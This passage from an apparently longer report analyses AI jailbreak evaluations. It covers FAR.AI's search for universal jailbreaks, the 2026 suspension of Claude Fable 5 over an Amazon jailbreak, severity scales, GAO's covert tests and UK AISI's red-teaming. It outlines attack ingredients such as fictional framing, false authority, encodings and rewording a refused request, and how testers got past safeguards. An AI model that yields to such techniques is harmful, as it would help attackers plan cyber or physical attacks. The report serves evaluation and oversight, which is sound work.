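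The judge is a serious weakness. On replies that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of all safe replies would report at least 37.9% of replies as unsafe, about twice the rate it reported for systems under attack. The labelled replies must have been unusually hard to judge, so nobody can use their error rates to correct the published percentages. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as precise and rely more on grades relative to a reference system. Relative grades help only with errors that affect all systems equally.

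They also conclude that baseline safety, meaning how a system handles plain requests, and robustness to jailbreaks are related but separate properties. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, found the same in commercial models from late 2025. On standard safety tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.06% and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 66.60%. Under attack, Gemini scored 41.17% and Grok 46.39%, so the model with the higher standard score was easier to jailbreak.

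A smaller drop in score does not mean that a model is safer. In the same tests, GPT-5.2's score fell 37 points under attack, from 91.59% to 54.26%, while Grok's fell only 20. GPT-5.2 was still the safer model in both conditions, because Grok had started much lower.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues wanted to know how easily an attacker could find a universal jailbreak. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as fictional framings, false claims of authority and text encodings, and adapted most of them from public sources. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

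Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they tested in stages. In each field, an attack first faced eight requests. If it worked on at least half of them, it went on to 24 new ones, and if it again worked on half, to the field's full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set, or 54 requests, in at least one field. The results for July 2026 were:

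| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Random search therefore greatly understates what a skilled person can do. The results also varied by field, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. This is probably partly because the systems around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests before the model could reply.

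The $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one:

cost ≈ price per try × tries per attack × attacks tested before one works

The estimate is higher if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because an attacker is less likely to find one when they are clustered than when the same number are scattered. In this calculation, the attacker tests each attack on eight requests and runs only the promising attacks on 103 requests, which is usually enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%.

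The price varies considerably with the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. The estimate for one careful attacker is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the first screening. All three figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay, and the order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

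The figure of more than $14,000 is a lower bound rather than an average, because there were no jailbreaks to divide by. Timm and colleagues calculated it from a rate of three successes in 1,000, roughly the highest underlying rate that is plausible after a count of zero. If they had tested 10,000 attacks and still found nothing, the same calculation would have given a figure about ten times as high, although the model would have been no safer. The reported gap between the models therefore reflects the number of attacks tested as well as the strength of the safeguards.

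### What zero successes in 1,000 can exclude

If a share p of all possible combinations works on a model, the chance that none of 1,000 drawn at random works is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. If none of the 1,000 works, we can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all possible combinations work.

The sample is enough to show a real difference between the models. If 1.8% of the pool worked on Claude Fable 5, as the sample suggests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance of finding none that worked would be about one in 77 million.

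But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so there could still be hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks of the kinds FAR.AI tested. If there were 300,000, an attacker trying combinations at random would have about a one-in-four chance of finding one within the first 100 attacks, for much less than $14,000. The expert's 500 failures make that number less likely, since the same attacks did so well on the other two models. However, the expert chose those attacks rather than sampling them at random, so the failures do not lower the 0.3% limit by any definite amount.

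The judge and the threshold leave more room for an effective attack to go uncounted. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and would not count as universal. This calculation assumes the misses are spread evenly, which may not be true. When people checked 200 random replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers, they found no successful jailbreaks. An attack that worked on half of the requests would also not count as universal, though it could be very useful to a criminal.

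The calculation also covers only attacks in the pool. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly change a prompt based on the model's replies, which cost more but can be especially effective against well-defended models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an undated talk, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that more hands-on testing had broken every leading system testers tried, taking between 10 minutes and 7 hours. These results don't show whether Claude Fable 5 would also fall, but they are a reason not to treat zero successes as proof that no jailbreak exists.

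### When two results can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, which rules out comparing the best of 392 tries with a single try. Each rate must also be a valid measurement, which requires requests that are actually harmful and a judge whose errors do not favour one side of the comparison. They found that published studies often fail to explain how they calculated their rates, so readers cannot check either condition.

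FAR.AI's comparison does fairly well on both. All four models faced the same requests, attacks and judge. Checked against people's labels, the judge missed 24.7% of successful jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on the older Grok 4.3. The Claude and GPT samples contained no successful jailbreaks, so this share can't be calculated for them, but a difference in judging would have to be enormous to explain 385 against zero.

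Comparisons between separate tests are much weaker evidence. An earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points, and the current version found 7.57. Maple and colleagues warn that the smaller gap is not direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. A company that cites a falling jailbreak success rate as proof of better safeguards needs to have run the same test both times.

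### From a result to a conclusion

One successful jailbreak proves that the safeguards can fail in that way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red-teaming as an "existence proof", which needs no statistics. But one success doesn't show how often the safeguards fail. If a model failed once in a million attempts, ten million attempts would probably produce about ten jailbreaks, and one of them might be reported in the news. To learn more, an investigator has to find out how many attempts came before the success and whether the same prompt works on other requests.

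When a jailbreak has a high success rate over many requests, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and the result suggests a general weakness in the safeguards. To draw this inference, testers need to send the same requests without the jailbreak, with the same number of tries, and compare the results. Otherwise the success rate may include answers the model would have given anyway.

A low cost of attack is more informative about practical risk because it accounts for the number of tries. It also shows that an attacker with little money could get past the safeguards. When rival models withstand the same attacks, as in FAR.AI's test, a limit that all developers face cannot explain the low cost. FAR.AI used this reasoning to propose a minimum standard for safeguards. However, a low cost does not show how much damage the answers could do. Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were specific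 and relevant, but not whether the instructions were correct.

A test that finds no jailbreak is evidence only about the attacks tried, on one version of a system at one time. In its announcement, FAR.AI wrote of its own best results, "That is not a certificate of safety." Passing also doesn't prove that the system is useful, since a chatbot that refused every request would pass. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones under attack.

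## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale that followed

A month before FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model because of a much narrower jailbreak, and Anthropic took it offline worldwide for almost three weeks. The suspension followed from a national-security order, not from an official finding that Anthropic had been careless. Much of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure that.

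### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, together with Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at hacking, so Anthropic put extra safeguards on Fable 5, the public version. In a test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model without safeguards turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's latest Opus model. In Fable 5, a probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier. If these safeguards block a request, Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead.

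Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next few days from unnamed sources on both sides. On Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. One official said the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and that it received no further details.

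The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### The legal instrument

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

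Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, set out in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

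Both grounds concern the danger of a technology reaching an adversary rather than negligence, and an official can invoke them however carefully the company built the technology. The department did not have to show that Anthropic had breached a duty or that anyone had suffered harm, and no court heard evidence before the order took effect. The department's later decision to lift the controls likewise did not clear Anthropic of carelessness.

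The order was also legally contestable. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national-security grounds. Export rules normally apply when a company sends technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner, but a chatbot's user receives only answers, not the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that the department had issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote access to cloud software as outside the controls. A bill pending in Congress would extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that those powers did not already cover it.

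Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible defence of the order. A foreign laboratory could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so giving access might amount to releasing the technology. However, the rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exclude compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. The essay also notes that the military-intelligence regulation covers specific countries, while the order covered foreign nationals of every country.

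An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. Members of Congress had already written to the department on June 18. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) described the order as apparently a significant new application of export-control powers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review. These criticisms concern the government's powers and procedure, so a court could accept all of them without deciding whether Fable 5's safeguards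 were good enough.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The fullest independent description of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works.

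Repaired code could also help an attacker, because comparing it with the original reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But the company found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

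Moussouris concluded that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard, since defenders ask for this kind of work every day. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic did choose her to read the report, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen it.

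Whether this was a jailbreak depends on what Anthropic meant to block. Fable 5 refused one request but did closely related work when the researchers asked differently, so in that sense they got around a safeguard. Anthropic classed the result as a minor jailbreak that reached only into its classifiers' safety margin, which would mean the safeguard failed where failure did little damage.

### The case for the order and the case against it

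David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. By Sacks's account, the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call such a bypass unimportant.

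Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to the company, the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled every model with this kind of weakness, "it would essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading developers.

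An administration official partly answered this by telling Axios that other models fell short of Mythos's abilities, so the administration did not regard them as national-security threats. A rule limited to models at that level would not stop every release, but it would still leave open whether the jailbreak gave anyone access to Mythos-level abilities.

*The Once and Future Fable 3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, strongly opposes the order but offers a good argument for it. If a bear escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, the escape is still worrying. Amazon's researchers might likewise have found a route to far more dangerous abilities and used it only on easy problems. The commentary proposes testing this on unpatched software in which Mythos has found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot find, to see whether someone using the Amazon technique on Fable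 5 can exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's published comparison established that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. Anthropic also asserted that the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison did not establish that the technique would fail on harder problems. The government published no evidence that it would succeed on them.

The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Refusing to act on a clear account of the jailbreak would count against Anthropic in any later argument about reasonable care. But if the company had 90 minutes and no details, it had little chance to reproduce the attack, let alone train a new classifier. The public accounts don't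 settle which version is closer to the truth. The LessWrong commentary describes the government's technical case as nonsense but still faults Anthropic for not taking the model down first and arguing afterwards, since a future request might be better founded.

The government may have had concerns beyond the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

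### "No universal jailbreak" and the pre-release tests

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The system card, published three days earlier, gives the results behind this claim and defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. Most of the testers worked from a set of realistic hacking tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so a failed attempt would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

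| Tester | System tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some multi-step malicious work |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
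| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more on another method | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |

The automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 when those models had their usual safeguards, so the new safeguards made a large difference. The public bounty is less informative than its size suggests because participants attacked a different model, couldn't automate their attacks through a programming interface, and couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

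UK AISI's results are harder to fit with Anthropic's public account. Within a few hours, its red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agents, which sometimes completed several steps of a malicious task. They could not reliably get an agent to finish a long task, and they were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

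Anthropic's claim is defensible under its own definition, because a jailbreak that cannot complete a long attack does not unblock most cyber tasks. But the June 12 statement did not mention that a government team had already made substantial progress. Anthropic also wrote that it had received no report of "a concerning non-universal potential jailbreak that led to a harmful result", which is difficult to reconcile with UK AISI's findings unless "harmful result" excludes anything that happens in a test. The company had not concealed the findings, since it had published them in the system card.

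UK AISI warned that it had worked in a compressed period with methods it was still adapting, so the time taken was not a measure of the safeguards' relative strength. Its results therefore do not show that Fable 5's safeguards fall in a few hours. CNAS reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Fable 5 appears to have held up better, although UK AISI cautioned against direct comparisons between its tests.

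These results are more useful than the Amazon report for judging Anthropic's care, because they show what the company knew when it released the model. Another tester, ALICE, could not complete any of the set tasks but found that the classifiers blocked borderline requests inconsistently. Amazon's researchers exploited a similar weakness, so Anthropic had some warning. It released Fable 5 because it judged that such weaknesses would give attackers little they could not get from existing models.

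### The fix and its price

The government relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26, Lutnick exempted approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, allowing them to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, but only for users the government had approved. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day.

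By then Anthropic, working with the government, had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the answers in the remaining cases might not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block it, but the additional blocking of harmless requests was the kind of drawback she expected.

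The 99% figure applies to one technique, not to jailbreaks in general. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view, the order is hard to explain as a response to unusually weak safeguards, though even strong safeguards may be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model.

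Alongside the fix, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard. The president had set up a voluntary scheme on June 2 under which developers could share models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they didn't follow the scheme. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to cooperate whether or not it thought it had done anything wrong.

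Anthropic later revised its restrictions again. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5, Anthropic explains that the new model allows some vulnerability discovery, which Fable 5's classifiers had often blocked. A prompt that counted as a minor jailbreak in June could thus be an ordinary request to a later model.

The company also expanded its monitoring of past use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for possible harm after it replies. On Fable 5, this method flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had identified, and 1% of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that, since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. They do not say which models the misuse involved, but the finding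 shows that a lack of detected misuse can reflect weak detection.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor using the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
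- Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

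The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is 0, the assessor assigns CJS-0, however easy or widely known the technique is.

The calculated level is a minimum, to guard against a company explaining away an embarrassing score. An assessor may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

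It also deals with one of the problems of adding scores together. A powerful technique known only to one trusted tester may get the same total as a much weaker one that anyone can find online. An assessor who thinks the total understates the danger of the first technique can raise its level, but cannot lower the level of the second if the total exaggerates its danger.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same output from a jailbroken model today would be rated CJS-0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so attackers gain nothing by using the model.

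If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the same reasoning would put that jailbreak at or near CJS-0. Other models could produce the same results, so the technique's ease of use would make little or no difference. But this assumes that the report's examples are a fair sample of what the technique can do. An assessor who suspected that it could also find flaws no other model could find would have to test that before scoring the capability gain. The scale gives the two sides shared terms for describing severity, but they would still need the results of such a test, which neither side published in June.

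### The CNAS proposal

CNAS had put forward its own four axes on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is the range of prompts and subjects on which a jailbreak works. Depth is whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task carried out by an agent. "Unlocks" means the danger of what the attacker obtains, taking into account whether it was already available elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can get or reproduce the technique. The two schemes overlap as follows:

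| Question | CJS scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely does the technique work? | Breadth, across cyber tasks | Universality, across all subjects |
| How long a task can it sustain? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work remains for the attacker? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

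UK AISI's jailbreak worked better on single questions than on long tasks. The statement that testers had found "no universal jailbreak" does not convey that difference, and describing the jailbreak's depth would have helped.

The larger difference is who assesses jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variants, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity. The government would then match its response to the risk. It might ask for a fix to the one jailbreak, broader changes to the safeguards, or identity checks for users. It would cut off public access only in more serious cases. It could also help likely targets strengthen their security. Testing other companies' models would have directly addressed the central dispute about Fable 5, because the government would have had its own measure of what the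 jailbreak added. But CNAS does not propose a formula for combining its axes, so two officials could still disagree about the right response to the same evidence.

### Who assigns the score, and what the scale omits

Anthropic's draft names no outside body to assign the scores, so a developer could end up grading jailbreaks of its own products. The rule against lowering a level gives only limited protection, because most of the judgement goes into the scores that determine the level. A developer that decides too readily that other tools can do the same thing will score the capability gain at zero and never have to explain away a higher level. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that laboratories already contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests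 models for developers, so he has direct experience of the problem but also a professional interest in a larger role for outside testers.

Measuring severity against existing tools has another weakness. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability, and all of them are easy to jailbreak, each company can argue that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing because the others are available. Every score might be low even though the combined risk was high. The comparison is still informative, because fixing one model does little good if an attacker can switch to another. But a low score in this case doesn't show that any one model is safe, and it is a reason to act on all of them.

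The scale also covers only cyberattacks. Fable 5 has separate classifiers for biology and chemistry, and a jailbreak that defeated those would need a different assessment. The Log4Shell example, in which a public scanner catches up, does not apply easily to instructions for making a weapon, because the victims cannot install a patch.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a broader scale, from 0 to 10, used alongside a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks. A technique scores higher if it affects more companies and models, adapts more easily to different subjects, or produces more dangerous output. On the CJS scale, breadth instead depends on the range of attacks a jailbreak enables. The same jailbreak could rank near the top on one scale and near the bottom on the other, so readers need to know which scale produced a score to interpret it.

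In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft, and no other developer or government appeared to have adopted it.

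## How government testers and auditors report jailbreaks

Several public bodies test chatbots' safeguards and publish their findings, each in its own terms. In 2026, American and British testers both reported getting past the safeguards of leading models. Neither reported that a company had ignored its own procedures or misjudged a risk. Those findings would require other kinds of audit.

### GAO's covert tests

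In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested four chatbots without telling the companies that run them. In October, GAO sent the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), to Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested it. GAO released the report to the public on November 18. GAO normally reviews government programmes, so an audit of commercial products was unusual.

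GAO picked the four most popular platforms based on usage statistics: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. With advice from experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and replaced their names with letters in the report. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), the investigators tested each platform only once.

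All four platforms produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. Each plan included specific targets, locations and methods, and three also suggested when to act. The safeguards reacted on every platform, by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account. GAO got round them each time with what it calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". It has not published its prompts or the technical details of the plans.

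The investigators then checked whether the plans would work. They agreed with experts on which parts they could safely verify, did their own research and surveillance, and consulted specialists, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the checks also found mistakes, with one plan putting roads in the wrong places and another overlooking high walls. GAO still judged all four plans good enough to carry out. Its checks went further than FAR.AI's test, which did not assess whether answers were correct.

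Safeguards can do well when measured by prompt and still fail to stop investigators from finishing a harmful task, as one company's own analysis shows. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports Walsh's account of a discussion with the company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. Its representatives said that about a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. Those shares leave no room for harmful answers, yet GAO got its plan. Either the thirds were very rough, or the company classed as benign some answers that became dangerous in combination.

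### What four successes out of four can show

Four successes in four attempts is a small sample, but it gives a rough lower bound on the success rate. If a tester like GAO's had only a 47% chance of succeeding against a leading platform within 12 hours, four successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The true chance is therefore probably higher than 47%, assuming it was similar for all four platforms. Even if the platforms were named, one test of each would be too few to rank them by safety, and the two scenarios may not have been equally hard.

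It is also unclear how much the chatbots added to what a terrorist could already do. GAO says on its website that the information "wasn't new", but that the platforms turned it into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. That would be a real advantage to an attacker, but GAO's summary includes no measurements to support the comparison. A controlled trial would give the same task to two groups of similar people, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and have experts rate the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Without such a trial, the tests are strong evidence that the safeguards failed but weaker evidence that the chatbots would make an attacker more capable.

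The companies did not dispute the main point, and Anthropic accepted that persistent testers can extract harmful material by lying about why they want it. But Anthropic also said that it could not verify GAO's findings, and it objected to the comparison between models. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their products since. The tests were about seven months old at publication. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, which should let them look for the weaknesses. Outsiders cannot do so while the platforms are anonymous.

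GAO's report offers observations but no recommendations. It concludes that the technology "can potentially be dangerous" in its current state and that its misuse is a growing risk. FedScoop quotes Walsh as saying more broadly that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them." The tests support this if it means that the companies cannot reliably stop misuse. They are not evidence that the models act on their own, because an investigator steered each one towards the plan. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has promised early hearings on AI risks.

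### How UK AISI measures expert time

UK AISI usually works with a developer's cooperation. Its red-teamers report what they find and help the company fix it. They mainly measure how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, counts a jailbreak as successful only if it reliably extracts forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

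By that standard, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but the time needed varied widely. On requests about biological misuse, one system took 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known technique worked. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new technique. Davies, who leads this work, reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological requests but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies also reports that among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

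The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change from minutes to hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That figure comes from two systems and one subject. If companies releasing models at about the same time can differ tenfold, some of the 40-fold gap may come from which two systems the institute compared. "Every system can be jailbroken" and "safeguards have improved 40-fold" each fairly summarise part of the same evidence, but on their own they give very different impressions.

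Davies also calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the team's skill and prior knowledge, both of which change as attackers learn. A novice would probably take much longer. The institute also warns that a model's compliance does not necessarily indicate risk, since a novice may not be able to use the answer.

The part of AISI's work most relevant to fault is its explanation of why some systems resist jailbreaks better than others. AISI attributes most of the variation to the effort and money that companies put into building and testing their defences, and to their choice of which products get the best ones. If that is right, a system that falls to a well-known attack within minutes reflects a decision about priorities more than a limit of the technology. In data from a public competition run with Gray Swan, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only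 about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). This makes capability an unlikely explanation, but the data do not measure spending, so an auditor who suspects underinvestment still has to look at the company's records.

Most comparisons in the *Trends Report* don't name the companies, but the institute has published some results that do, including its six-hour universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks carried out by agents. Because OpenAI had chosen the requests, nobody could argue that it had meant to allow the answers. Anthropic made that argument about Amazon's tests of Fable 5.

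OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity before release. After the institute reported the jailbreak, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a version of the system that OpenAI had since changed, and there is no equivalent figure for the updated version.

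### CAISI's comparison with Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI, the US counterpart to UK AISI, published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American reference models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the most secure of the DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In prompt injection tests, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions diverting them from the user's task.

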